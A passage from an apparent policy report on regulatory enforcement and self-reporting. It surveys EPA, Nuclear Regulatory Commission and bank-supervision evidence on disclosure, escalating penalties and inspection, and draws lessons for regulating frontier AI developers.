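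A less encouraging study of 178 chemical facilities found no difference in later emissions between those that had disclosed violations and those that had not. But a sample of that size could easily miss a 20% change. A plant's emissions also depend heavily on what it makes, so better auditing might reduce its accidents without changing its total emissions much.

### Are disclosers different to begin with?

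Companies choose whether to report, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their later behavior. Matching reduces this problem. Toffel and Short also compared each facility with its own past, which controls for anything that stays constant, such as its location. They checked that accident trends were similar in both groups before the disclosures.

None of this can rule out that some other change, made at about the same time as the disclosure, caused the improvement. Suppose a chemical plant hires a new safety manager, who orders an audit, reports what it finds and replaces the worst tanks. The plant discloses a violation and then has fewer accidents, but hiring the manager caused both. The matched plants had identical records and no new manager, so the improvement would look like an effect of the plant's decision to police itself.

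If facilities that disclose violations tend to have fewer accidents afterwards, a regulator can inspect them less, whether disclosure made them safer or they were improving anyway. The reason matters more when the regulator is deciding whether to offer more generous credit for disclosure. If the companies that disclose were improving anyway, more credit will bring in more reports without making anybody safer.

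Toffel and Short argue that disclosing a violation is a more reliable signal than joining most voluntary programs, because a company with a lot to hide would be afraid to attract attention. EPA staff were divided. One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a company that had disclosed, but another said he would be more suspicious, since a facility that gets one thing wrong is probably getting others wrong. On average, the EPA scrutinized disclosers less, as Stafford had also found over a shorter period.

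Regulators could distinguish between disclosers this way because they had years of inspection records on each facility. Nobody has such records on frontier developers, whose reporting duties are still new. A state that receives a candid report from a developer can't yet check it against a history of compliance, so it has less reason than the EPA had to relax its scrutiny.

### Leniency without inspection

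The EPA kept inspecting and prosecuting throughout, so none of these studies observed leniency on its own. They show that although the same offer of leniency applied nationwide, reports came disproportionately from companies that had reason to expect an inspection. Toffel and Short take this to mean that regulators must spend heavily on enforcement to get companies to police themselves. The same offer would probably work much less well without inspectors.

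The EPA may soon provide a better test of why companies report their own violations. In December 2025, its acting enforcement chief told staff to look for the quickest and cheapest route to compliance and to promote voluntary audits and self-reporting (Pritzlaff 2025, *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*). Staff can still use formal enforcement when milder methods fail, or immediately in some cases, including emergencies with significant harm and serious violations that a company knowingly repeats. Geis and Patel (2026), in *Aligning With EPA's 'Compliance First' Enforcement Policy*, report that critics, including former officials, say the policy weakens deterrence. If the critics are right, and if companies report mainly because they fear inspection, voluntary disclosures should fall over the next few years even as the EPA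 encourages them.

It is too early to tell how the memo has affected voluntary disclosure. EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) counts 538 voluntary disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities, and nearly 8,300 inspections in fiscal 2025, which ended more than two months before the memo. An earlier count put disclosures through the portal at about 545 a year. The two figures show no sign of a collapse, although they don't measure quite the same thing.

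People disagree about whether enforcement has declined. The EPA reports 2,127 concluded civil cases, the most in nine years. *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* (Stoll and Fredrickson, 2026) cites three independent analyses of the same report that found a record plunge. Former officials credit the previous administration for the good numbers, according to *Trump EPA touts enforcement. Ex-staffers credit Biden* (Bogardus, 2026). Cases can take years to conclude, so the number of concluded cases can be high even when fewer new ones are being opened.

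### Rare and severe incidents

The evidence is weakest for the events that worry AI regulators most. The Audit Policy gives no credit for violations that cause serious harm, and companies used it mainly to admit to missing paperwork, so its record can't show whether a company would report a disaster or near disaster in return for a lower penalty. Such a company would have far more to lose from publicity than GTE did over its batteries, and the scarcity of disclosures about pollution suggests that this risk would strongly discourage reporting.

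One-time releases are the closest thing in these studies to an AI incident, but Toffel and Short tracked them as an outcome after companies had disclosed other violations. The releases were also common, averaging 1.7 per facility in the sample beforehand, and they included emissions from cleanup work and natural disasters as well as accidents. A plant that has fewer leaks after an audit is not necessarily less likely to explode, because leaks and explosions may have different causes.

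The method doesn't transfer well to frontier AI either. Even with 688 disclosers and thousands of matched facilities, the researchers could not tell whether disclosers with poor records had improved slightly or not at all. There are only a few frontier developers and a handful of known incidents a year, so a similar comparison could not detect a 20% change in either reporting or safety.

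## Does harsher treatment of repeat polluters reduce harm?

American polluters complied with the rules a good deal of the time, as the article *Regulatory dealing* points out, even though the EPA rarely pursued the violations it saw and the expected penalties when it did were small compared with the cost of complying. In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington suggested that companies complied because regulators treat a company more harshly after catching it, so a violation risks more than a fine. This is escalation with fewer steps than the enforcement pyramid, and economists have since estimated how much pollution it prevents.

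### A good group and a bad group

In Harrington's model, the regulator sorts plants into two groups. A plant in the good group that is caught breaking the rules moves to the bad group, where fines are heavier and inspections more frequent. It can return once an inspector finds it complying.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying costs a plant $100,000 a year and, for simplicity, that plants in both groups have a one-in-five chance of being inspected each year. A violation draws no fine in the good group and a $400,000 fine in the bad group. The expected fine in the bad group is therefore $80,000 a year, less than the cost of complying. If nothing else were at stake, the plant would violate every year and pay any fines.

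But a plant that complies in the bad group also has a one-in-five chance of returning to the good group, where it can ignore the rules until an inspector next catches it. If the plant values next year's money at 90% of this year's, it is about $217,000 better off in the good group. A one-in-five chance of that, a year from now, is worth about $39,000, which is more than the extra $20,000 that complying costs. So the plant complies whenever it is in the bad group. In the long run it spends half its time there, so it complies half the time and never pays a fine. If every plant faced the same $400,000 fine every year, none would comply.

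The result depends on the plant's costs. With these numbers, a plant whose compliance costs exceed about $131,000 a year would stay in the bad group and keep paying fines. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) found that Harrington's conclusion does not necessarily hold when companies have different costs that the regulator doesn't know. People may also calculate less carefully than the model assumes. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested the model in a laboratory and found that participants' compliance changed less sharply than predicted.

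*Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation, in which the agency tolerates some violations to get better compliance elsewhere. A company with two plants might clean up one because the EPA overlooks violations at the other. Either this tolerance or escalation could produce few fines and high compliance, so Harrington's puzzle doesn't by itself show that escalation works.

### Fining only the plants that don't fix the problem

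*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates the effect of escalation, or treating repeat polluters more harshly, under the Clean Air Act. The paper assumes that imposing fines creates legal work and political opposition for a regulator, so a policy that gets the same repairs with fewer fines is better. Its appendix uses a two-period case to show why escalation might do this.

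Suppose a plant has a violation in the first period. It can pay $100,000 for a repair that works 80% of the time. Without a repair, the violation continues into the second period. There is also a 25% chance of a new violation in the second period. The table compares three rules, each with the smallest fine that would persuade the plant to pay for the repair.

| Rule | Fine needed | Average total fines paid by a plant that attempts the repair |
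|---|---|---|
| Fine every outstanding violation in each period | $125,000 | $181,250 |
| Fine only a plant with two outstanding violations | $500,000 | $25,000 |
| Fine only a plant that had a violation and did not attempt a repair | $100,000 | $0 |

If the regulator fines every violation, the plant pays $125,000 in the first period, before it can fix anything, so that payment does nothing to encourage the repair. Fining only double violations avoids that payment, but the fine has to be large because the repair reduces the chance of a double violation by only 20 percentage points. A regulator with a low cap on its fines may not be able to use this rule.

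Fining plants only when they don't attempt the repair is the cheapest option. A plant that tries pays no fine, even if the repair fails. But the regulator must be able to tell a real attempt from a token one.

### What the Clean Air Act data show

The EPA classifies each plant as in compliance, a violator, or a "high priority violator", the last for especially serious or repeated violations. Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that became a high priority violator in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. When a smaller release followed in 2012, regulators doubled the fine because of the refinery's status. The refinery returned to ordinary treatment in 2013, after it made two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

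The study covers 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. Plants were in compliance in 95.6% of its roughly 2.4 million quarterly observations. An earlier version breaks down the treatment plants received each quarter by their status in the previous quarter.

| Previous status | Chance of an inspection | Average fine | Chance of a new violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% |
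| Violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% |

These averages include the many quarters without a fine. They don't show that escalation works, since high priority violators may receive bigger fines because they commit worse violations. To separate the effect of escalation from the severity of the violations, the researchers modeled a plant's choice each quarter. The regulator decides whether to inspect, then any violations and fines follow, and the plant learns its new status. A plant that is out of compliance then decides whether to invest in pollution control now or wait. Investing costs money but makes a return to compliance more likely. Of the high priority violators that invested, 49% were back in compliance the next quarter, 26% had become ordinary violators and 25% were still high priority violators.

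The researchers infer how much a plant dislikes each status from when it invests. The larger the fines a plant tolerates before investing, and the longer it tolerates them, the more investment must cost it relative to fines. Fines and inspections escalate at different rates across regions and industries, which helps the researchers separate the burden of a fine from that of an inspection or of the status itself. For the largest group of plants, about 44% of the total, an investment is as burdensome as a $450,000 fine, an inspection as a $37,400 fine, and each quarter as a high priority violator as a $5,600 fine, in addition to the extra fines and inspections that status brings.

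An average fine of $8,050 a quarter would be unlikely to persuade a plant to spend the equivalent of $450,000. In the model, plants also invest to avoid inspections, and because the cost of investing varies from quarter to quarter, a plant may invest when it is low.

Blundell and colleagues then simulated how plants with these costs would behave under other policies. To remove escalation, they set equal fines for violators and high priority violators within each region, industry and level of potential harm, and set the cost of the high priority label itself to zero.

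| Average per plant per quarter | Existing policy | No escalation, same total fines | No escalation, same pollution damage | Double fines for high priority violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of plants that are high priority violators | 1.4% | 30.8% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Fines | $320 | $320 | $1,980 | $360 |
| Pollution damage | $1.53 million | $4.04 million | $1.53 million | $1.48 million |

Without harsher treatment of repeat polluters, pollution damage would be 164% higher if total fines stayed the same, and the regulator would have to collect 519% more in fines to keep damage at its present level. The gain from escalation is larger in the version of the model that lets plants' costs differ. Plants with cheap repairs fix the problem while their fines are still low, and the heavy fines fall on those that wait. Raymond's doubt about Harrington's theory therefore doesn't seem to apply here.

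Escalating penalties further would do little more to reduce harm. Doubling the fines for high priority violators raises total fines by 13% and cuts pollution damage by only 3.3%. Charging every violator for all the extra damage it did would reduce damage more, by about 14%, but the average fine would be 173 times its present level. Few regulators could impose fines that large, so escalation serves as a substitute. New York and Illinois have written a mild form of escalation into their AI laws. Their maximum penalties triple after a first violation, while the EPA's average fine rises about thirteenfold between its two violator statuses.

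### How much weight the simulation can bear

No regulator has tried these alternatives. In the simulation without escalation, nearly a third of plants become high priority violators, which nobody has observed, so the model has to extrapolate. The estimates are also imprecise. The $4.04 million figure has a standard error of $1.19 million, so the true increase in damage could plausibly range from slight to about 300%. For the $1,980 in fines, the 90% confidence interval runs from $1,465 to $6,750. Even the low end is more than four times the present level, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

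The researchers also had no direct record of investments. They inferred most of them from EPA entries saying that a violation had been resolved, so the link they found between investing and returning to compliance is partly a result of how they measured investment. A check against Texas records was moderately reassuring. Among plants in both sets of records, 45% of the inferred investments matched a new pollution control device within a year.

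For AI, the most important limitation is that the model barely covers prevention. In the model, violations occur at random, and the plant mainly decides when to fix them. Blundell and colleagues acknowledge that the study understates the value of escalation if the threat of it also makes plants more careful beforehand. The 164% is an estimate of how much damage escalation prevents by getting known problems repaired. A frontier AI regulator would want that too, but it mainly wants to prevent a first catastrophe, and the study provides little evidence on whether escalation would help with that.

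Escalation also depends on repeated violations. The EPA could sort its plants because inspectors and the plants themselves recorded thousands of violations, and economists could put a dollar value on the pollution. A developer with one reportable incident every few years would rarely change status, and the regulator would learn little from its record.

### What other plants learn from a fine

One advantage of a small industry is that everyone in it notices a fine. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Regulators fined them only 24 times for the water pollution in question, and the average fine was $48,000. In the year after a fine, the statewide violation rate was about two-thirds lower than it would otherwise have been. Nearly all of this reduction came from a change in the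 regulator's reputation, and other mills in the state improved almost as much as the fined mill. In the second year, the reduction shrank to about 27%, too small to distinguish from chance.

Regulators also issued 44 formal notices and orders without a fine, and these had no detectable effect. This casts some doubt on the enforcement pyramid, which relies on warnings as a middle step, although a small effect would be hard to detect with so few cases.

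Regulators tend to impose fines after a bad spell, but recovery that would have happened anyway probably explains little of the fall in violations. Unexplained bad spells at a mill faded within about three months, and fines came more than five months after the violation on average. In *Enforcement and over-compliance*, Shimshack and Ward also found that many plants already below their legal limits cut pollution further when regulators fined another plant.

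If other companies learn this much from a fine, it matters what they think the fine was for. The mills had to report their discharges every month, whether or not they had exceeded a limit, so a missing report would have stood out. An AI developer reports only when something has gone wrong, so a lack of reports could mean that it had no incidents or that it didn't report them. If a developer is fined after reporting its own incident, other developers could take the fine as a warning against unsafe conduct or against reporting.

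### Frequent and infrequent violators

Shimshack and Ward's more recent paper, *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings* (2018), questions whether regulators should punish repeat violators more harshly. It examined 1,001 industrial plants under the Clean Water Act. Regulators fined frequent violators about six times as much per violation as infrequent ones. Yet a small increase in enforcement would deter ten times as many violations if regulators aimed it at infrequent violators rather than frequent ones.

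Frequent violators responded to the threat of a fine, and in absolute terms they responded more than infrequent ones. But threatening them places a greater burden on the regulator. A plant that violates every few months will repeatedly force the regulator to carry out its threat, with legal costs and political complaints each time, while a plant that violates once in ten years seldom will.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Shimshack and Ward asked where a regulator should direct a little more punishment. Their main analysis sorts plants into two fixed groups, so it leaves out most of the incentive to get out of the bad group. Blundell and colleagues asked what would happen without any escalation, and they too found that heavier fines for the worst group would achieve little. Together the studies suggest that some escalation is worthwhile, and that the EPA was already escalating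 about enough, or more than enough for water pollution.

### Should a self-reported violation count towards the record?

Under the Clean Air Act, a plant's report of its own violation can move it into violator status. It then faces more inspections and could face larger penalties for any further violation. This escalation can therefore discourage reporting even if the regulator waives the fine for the reported violation.

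The cost of a worse status works like collateral cost, except that the regulator controls it. Suppose a company has a one-in-five chance of being caught and faces a $1 million fine, which the regulator waives for self-reports. Publicity would cost it nothing, but a worse status would cost it $500,000 in future fines and inspections. If it stays silent, it expects to lose one-fifth of $1.5 million, or $300,000. If it reports and the violation counts fully toward its status, it loses $500,000, so it stays silent even though the regulator would waive the whole fine.

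| How a reported violation counts | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Does the company report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully | $500,000 | $300,000 | No |
| At half weight | $250,000 | $300,000 | Yes |
| Only if the company fails to correct it | The repair alone | $300,000 | Yes, if the repair costs less than about $300,000 |

Counting self-reported violations in full toward harsher treatment keeps the record simple and complete, and it prevents companies from erasing violations by reporting them. But it discourages reporting most among companies one violation away from that treatment, which are often the ones the regulator most needs to hear from.

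Discounting reported violations can solve this without weakening deterrence. In the example, the regulator could give a reported violation 60% of the usual weight, so that reporting costs $300,000, the same as not reporting. This applies Kaplow and Shavell's reporting discount to the record instead of the fine, and the discount is just as hard to set correctly in each case.

Counting only failures to correct resembles the cheapest rule in the two-period example. It also fits the evidence best, because the benefits that Blundell and colleagues estimated come largely from plants fixing known problems. But it gives companies little reason to prevent problems. A developer could report a different careless mistake every month, fix each one promptly and keep a clean record. The regulator could limit this by treating a recurrence of the same problem as a failure to correct it, much as the EPA's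 Audit Policy denies credit for close repeats. The rule also makes little sense for a violation that has killed somebody, since no repair can undo the harm. Such a violation should go on the record whoever reported it, though a discount for self-reporting might still be worthwhile if the regulator would probably not have found out otherwise.

A regulator might instead use self-reports to help decide where to send inspectors but not how much to fine. Companies would notice that too, because extra inspections are themselves a burden for many of them.

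All these options require a much heavier penalty for hiding a violation than for committing one. Blundell and colleagues treat polluters' own reports as accurate because hiding a violation is punished more heavily, but a plant that successfully hid one would appear in their data as complying. Under the Clean Water Act, most fines are in the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, while falsifying records can bring penalties in the hundreds of thousands, or prison. California's AI law, by contrast, sets the same $1 million maximum for failing to report an incident as for breaking a safety framework.

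## How does the US nuclear regulator treat problems that plants report themselves?

American nuclear plants routinely tell their regulator about faults and near misses, and they seldom pay a fine for them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the plants, along with hospitals, fuel factories and other users of radioactive material. In 2025 it took 71 "escalated" enforcement actions, its term for more serious ones, across all these licensees. Only 12 came with a fine, and the fines totaled $203,400, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). For the year before, the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* lists 73 such actions and $188,000 in fines.

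### What a plant has to report

Federal rules give a plant one hour to notify the NRC after it declares an emergency, and four or eight hours for most other urgent events. For many events, the plant must also send a written report within 60 days explaining the cause and its response. Plants must report conditions that could have stopped a safety system from working, even if the system wasn't needed at the time. A reactor would therefore have to report many kinds of near misses that the state AI laws don't cover.

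Reporting a problem doesn't make a plant immune from enforcement. The NRC's Enforcement Policy (2025) lists a company's own report, along with inspections and tips, as one of the ways an enforcement case begins. The NRC normally penalizes a plant for failing to report facts it knew, even if it didn't realize it had to report them, but not for failing to report a problem it was unaware of.

A revision of the policy took effect on February 27, 2026 (NRC, 2026), and the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026) updated the staff's instructions to match in July. The revision clarified many points but kept the basic steps for setting a fine. More changes may follow because President Trump has ordered a reform of the agency. In *Staff Requirements*, Safford (2025) told NRC staff to submit any resulting policy changes to the commissioners for approval.

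### Severity levels and minor matters

The NRC sorts violations into four severity levels, with a "minor" category below them. Level I covers violations that had, or could have had, serious consequences for safety or security. Level II covers significant consequences and level III moderate ones. Level IV violations are more than minor but had little potential to cause harm.

A violation can reach level I, the top level, without hurting anyone. The NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions* explains that a near miss can qualify if no barriers were left and only luck prevented an accident. The staff consider whether the plant had adequate control of the situation, and avoiding an accident only by luck suggests that it didn't.

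Most violations are level IV, the least serious level. The NRC normally treats these as "non-cited" if it has approved the plant's corrective action program, the internal system in which staff log problems and track repairs. The plant enters the problem in its program and fixes it within a reasonable time. The NRC describes the violation in an inspection report but sends no formal notice and imposes no fine. The plant loses this treatment if the violation was willful, except in some cases involving junior staff, or if an inspector finds that an earlier repair failed to stop the problem from recurring.

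If a plant has an approved program for fixing problems, the NRC usually issues a non-cited violation even when an inspector found the problem. A company without such a program has to find the violation itself to get the same treatment. In effect, the NRC rewards plants for having a reliable way to fix problems.

### One violation, four outcomes

At power reactors, the NRC normally reserves severity levels and fines for violations that caused actual harm, were willful, obstructed its oversight or fell outside its ordinary inspection findings. Suppose a reactor's staff change the settings of a backup cooling system without the required NRC approval. The new settings might have made the system fail in some accidents, so the plant must also report the problem. In this example, the NRC calls the unapproved change a level III violation.

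In *Proposed Revisions to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Enforcement Policy*, NRC Chairman Wright voted to approve the text that sets out the next steps, subject to some edits.

1. The NRC checks the plant's record. If the violation was not willful and the plant has had no other escalated action for two years (or since the last two inspections, if that is longer), the NRC skips the second step.
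2. It decides whether the plant deserves credit for identifying the problem.
3. It decides whether the plant corrected the problem promptly and comprehensively.
4. It considers whether anything unusual about the case calls for a higher or lower fine.

A plant pays no fine if it earns credit at every step that applies to it, the base fine if it misses one credit, and double the base fine if it misses both.

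The base fine depends on the kind of facility and the severity of the violation. For a power reactor, the NRC starts with the legal maximum, rounded down to the nearest $10,000. The NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) leaves that maximum at $372,240 per violation per day, so the starting amount is $370,000. (The table in the August 2025 policy still has $360,000.) The base fine is the full amount for a level I violation, 80% of it for level II and half for level III, which makes it $185,000 in the example.

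| What happened | Fine with a clean two-year record | Fine with another escalated action in that time |
|---|---|---|
| The plant found the problem and fixed it promptly | $0 | $0 |
| The plant found it but did not fix it properly | $185,000 | $185,000 |
| An inspector found it and the plant then fixed it promptly | $0 | $185,000 |
| A manager hid it and an inspector found out | $370,000 | $370,000 |

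The third row assumes that the plant should have found the problem earlier. If the plant could not reasonably have done so, the NRC would normally give it credit for identification anyway, and the plant would pay nothing.

The figure in the last row covers only the unapproved change. Deliberately failing to report the change is a separate violation, which is level II if the report would have led the NRC to make substantial further inquiries. The base fine for a level II violation is $296,000. Doubling would raise it to $592,000, but the legal maximum is $372,240, so the manager's decision could cost the company $742,240 for the two violations together.

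It could also cost far more. If a plant knew of a violation at level III or above and had a clear chance to correct it, the NRC may fine the plant for each day the violation continued. Thirty days of maximum fines would total about $11.2 million. The plant in the second row could also face daily fines, although it hid nothing. The Justice Department can also prosecute some violations as crimes.

If two plants have clean records and both fix a level III violation, the plant that found its own violation pays no less than the one whose violation an inspector found. Kaplow and Shavell, by contrast, recommended a discount for offenders who come forward. The NRC can do without that discount more easily than most regulators because reporting is compulsory and its inspectors already work on site.

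According to Morgan Lewis, the NRC sees the large share of violation notices without fines as a good sign, because it shows that most companies find and correct their own violations. The share is decent evidence that companies correct violations but much weaker evidence that they find them, since a plant with a clean record can avoid a fine even if it didn't find the violation itself.

### Rewarding a plant for looking

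Pfaff and Sanchirico worried that a company might avoid looking for its own violations. The NRC deals with this partly by asking, when an inspector finds a problem, whether an earlier audit, a warning from another plant or a repeated alarm should have revealed it. A plant that ignored such signs can lose its credit for identification.

The NRC can be more lenient about old, well-hidden faults. It may waive the fine for a level II or III violation in a plant's original engineering or design if the plant found it through a voluntary search, corrects it, and was unlikely to have found it through routine checks. If the fault is also unrelated to the plant's current performance, the NRC may choose not to issue a notice of violation. This is meant to get plants to search for subtle faults before an emergency exposes them. The plant has to make its own case for identification credit, because the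 NRC will not look for evidence of how hard the plant tried.

The NRC settles some cases through mediation. After someone left a reactor vessel valve in the wrong position at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, the NRC identified six apparent violations and went to mediation with the plant. In July 2025, the NRC agreed not to cite the violations or impose a fine. In return, Quad Cities agreed to wide-ranging corrective actions in a legally binding order. NRC staff say they use mediation to get broader corrective actions than ordinary enforcement would produce.

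The expected fine is too small, relative to a power company's revenue, to explain why plants report as much as they do. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in about $960,000 a day, so a full fine of $185,000 is less than five hours' sales. The fines in all 12 cases in 2025 would together barely cover one full fine, so almost certainly no reactor paid a full one that year.

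### More inspection without a fine

Since 2000, the NRC has handled most reactor problems through its Reactor Oversight Process. It gives inspectors' findings a color based, where possible, on how much the problem raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. Green means an increase of less than one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000, and red anything higher. Plants also submit figures on matters such as unplanned shutdowns, and the NRC colors these figures in a similar way.

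The colors determine how closely the NRC watches the plant.

| Performance category | What typically puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results green | Baseline inspection |
| 2 | One or two white results | Checks that the plant has found and fixed the cause |
| 3 | Several white results in one area, or one yellow | Makes a broader inspection of causes and their extent |
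| 4 | Several yellow results, one red, or a long-lasting decline | Sends a large team to examine the whole plant, often with binding orders |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Keeps the plant shut |

This resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, but the middle steps use inspection instead of punishment. A white finding doesn't normally lead to a fine, so the NRC can respond to a problem without first proving that anyone deserves punishment. A plant returns to the first category by fixing the problem and satisfying the inspectors.

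Even the lowest level of scrutiny, baseline inspection, takes thousands of hours per reactor, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The article reports that 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category for 2025 and the other five were in the second. The NRC carried out 156 security inspections at power plants that year, which produced 59 findings of very low significance and two escalated actions.

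More inspection is still a burden. The NRC bills plants for its inspectors' time, managers have to prepare for the visits, and investors notice when a plant drops a category. So a plant has some reason to argue that a problem is green when the NRC thinks it is white, and these disputes can last months. Hiding the problem is much riskier, because concealment moves the case back to severity levels and fines.

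### The industry's own inspectors

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran American reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every operator belongs to it. About every two years, INPO sends a team to watch each plant work for a couple of weeks. The team includes staff on loan from other plants. It describes the problems it finds in a confidential report to the plant's managers, and INPO grades the plant. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff can read the reports but generally don't keep copies, so the reports stay out of the public record.

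The political scientist Joseph Rees told INPO's story in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere would ruin all of them, which gave each a stake in how safely its worst competitor operated. INPO made use of this shared stake by showing chief executives at a yearly meeting how their plants compared. Executives who might not have minded a government fine hated to look bad in front of people they had known for decades. A plant's INPO grade also affected what it paid the industry's mutual insurer.

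Peer pressure had limits, as Rees shows with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticized the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In 1987 the NRC learned that control room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left.

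Rees concludes that INPO worked because it was backed by the NRC's enforcement power. An operator that ignored INPO could expect the NRC to find the same problems eventually, and the NRC could close the plant. INPO could be blunter than the NRC because its criticism stayed private and came from people who ran reactors. This account is persuasive, but it comes mostly from interviews and documents about one industry, and nobody can observe what American nuclear operators would have done with only one of the two organizations.

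### What inspectors miss

Official counts of violations include only those that somebody found. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), the economist Jonathan Feinstein tried to estimate how many others went undetected, using the records of more than 1,000 NRC inspections.

Feinstein's method relies on differences between inspectors. Suppose two inspectors visit equally well-run plants, and one reports violations on 40% of visits while the other reports them on 20%. If neither invents violations, at least 40% of visits involved a violation, so the second inspector caught at most half of them. Feinstein's statistical model applies similar reasoning to many inspectors, while allowing for differences between plants.

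He found that inspectors varied widely in how many violations they detected and that they missed many. The estimate depends on the model distinguishing lax inspectors from good plants, which is hard if the NRC sends its toughest inspectors to the worst plants. His data also come from the years around Three Mile Island, long before the present system. Still, the finding should worry any regulator that plans to rely on inspectors, because reactors were already among the most closely inspected workplaces in the country.

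Around 2000, electricity deregulation led utilities to sell about half of America's reactors to companies that earned money only when the plants ran. Critics feared that the new owners would skimp on safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. She found little evidence that safety got worse, and safety improved for a given amount of electricity generated.

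A likely reason is that many safety problems also stop a reactor from running, so an owner that wants to sell power has to prevent them. Hausman's measures included unplanned events and workers' radiation doses, which are harder to hide than a paperwork violation. These are also much more common than meltdowns, so a company could do well on all of the measures while neglecting rare risks.

Closer supervision may not always make a plant safer. Alfred Marcus reported in 1988 that plants with poor safety records tended to carry out new NRC requirements by rote and continued to perform poorly, while plants with good records kept more freedom to adapt the requirements and continued to perform well. His sample was small, and weak managers could have caused both the rote compliance and the poor results. Still, if a regulator responds to every decline in performance with more rules, a plant may become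 very good at following them without becoming much safer.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Acidic cooling water had leaked from a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

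Plant staff had missed or ignored signs of the leak for years. Acid deposits had built up on the lid, and rust clogged air filters so quickly that staff were changing them every day or two. In August 2001, after other plants had found cracked nozzles, the NRC asked operators to describe their inspections. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, gave misleading answers. It did not make clear that the deposits had kept its staff from seeing much of the lid.

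The NRC also failed. Its staff were worried enough to draft an order that would have shut the plant by the end of December. FirstEnergy wanted to keep running until a refueling stop planned for the end of March, and the NRC settled for February 16. The agency's inspector general later concluded that it had done so largely to save the company money. The NRC allowed the delay on the basis of a report that nobody had checked. Inspectors based at the plant had not recognized the leak, and the NRC had placed Davis-Besse in the top category of its Reactor Oversight Process.

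The plant stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy around $600 million in repairs and replacement power. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history. The legal maximum was then a little over $100,000 per violation per day, so the NRC could reach that figure only by counting many days. In 2006 the company agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, and admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC. Juries later convicted two former employees of concealing information from the agency.

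The fines and the settlement together came to about 6% of the cost of the shutdown. That cost gave FirstEnergy a strong reason to keep the plant safe but, once it had failed to, an equally strong reason to delay an inspection. A company that fears closure above all will be most tempted to mislead the regulator when an honest answer could lead to closure. The NRC's policy partly accounts for this by treating the deliberate withholding of information that would have led it to order a shutdown as a level I violation, the most serious kind.

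### The conditions behind the system

The NRC normally keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. They have offices on the site, can go almost anywhere without notice, attend meetings and read the plant's log of problems each day. Leaving a fault out of the log is therefore risky, because an inspector may see the fault or hear about it from a technician. Having inspectors on site also lets the NRC be lenient about minor problems, because they can check the following week whether the plant made the repair. The NRC reassigns inspectors after several years to keep them from growing too close to the plant.

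Davis-Besse also had resident inspectors. Having them on site makes detection more likely, but they still have to recognize what they see, and their superiors have to be willing to act on it.

Long-lived licenses matter almost as much. The NRC first licenses a reactor for up to 40 years and can then renew the license for 20 years at a time. The owner can't move the plant to another country or quickly replace it. In Scholz's game, a plant in this position gives the next round a very high weight, so it has good reason to protect its reputation with the NRC. The NRC can also suspend the license, and its readiness to do so at Peach Bottom made its milder measures more credible.

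The system also benefits from decades of experience with similar machines. Engineers can estimate how much a broken pump raises the risk of a meltdown, so the NRC and the plant have a common scale for deciding whether a fault is green or yellow. They still argue over ratings, but without that scale the NRC would find it much harder to match its scrutiny to the danger, and a plant that reported an unfamiliar fault would have little idea how the NRC would respond.

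## What happens when bank supervisors are slow to escalate?

Unlike the inspectors at Davis-Besse, who failed to recognize the leak, American bank supervisors have more often recognized a problem and then waited to act. When Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against the bank and its parent company. The Fed had also spent more than seven months working on an agreement that would have committed them to fix problems. Examiners had found these problems themselves, so better self-reporting would probably not have saved the bank.

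Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks. The Federal Reserve oversees bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that join its system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) oversees most other state-chartered banks and runs the fund that insures deposits. State regulators share supervision of the banks their states charter.

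### From a private finding to closure

Examiners inspect a bank at least once a year, or every 18 months if it is small and sound, and they work at the largest banks year-round. They can respond to a problem in several ways, ranging from mild to harsh.

| Measure | What it does | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisory finding | Tells the bank to fix a problem, usually by a set date | No |
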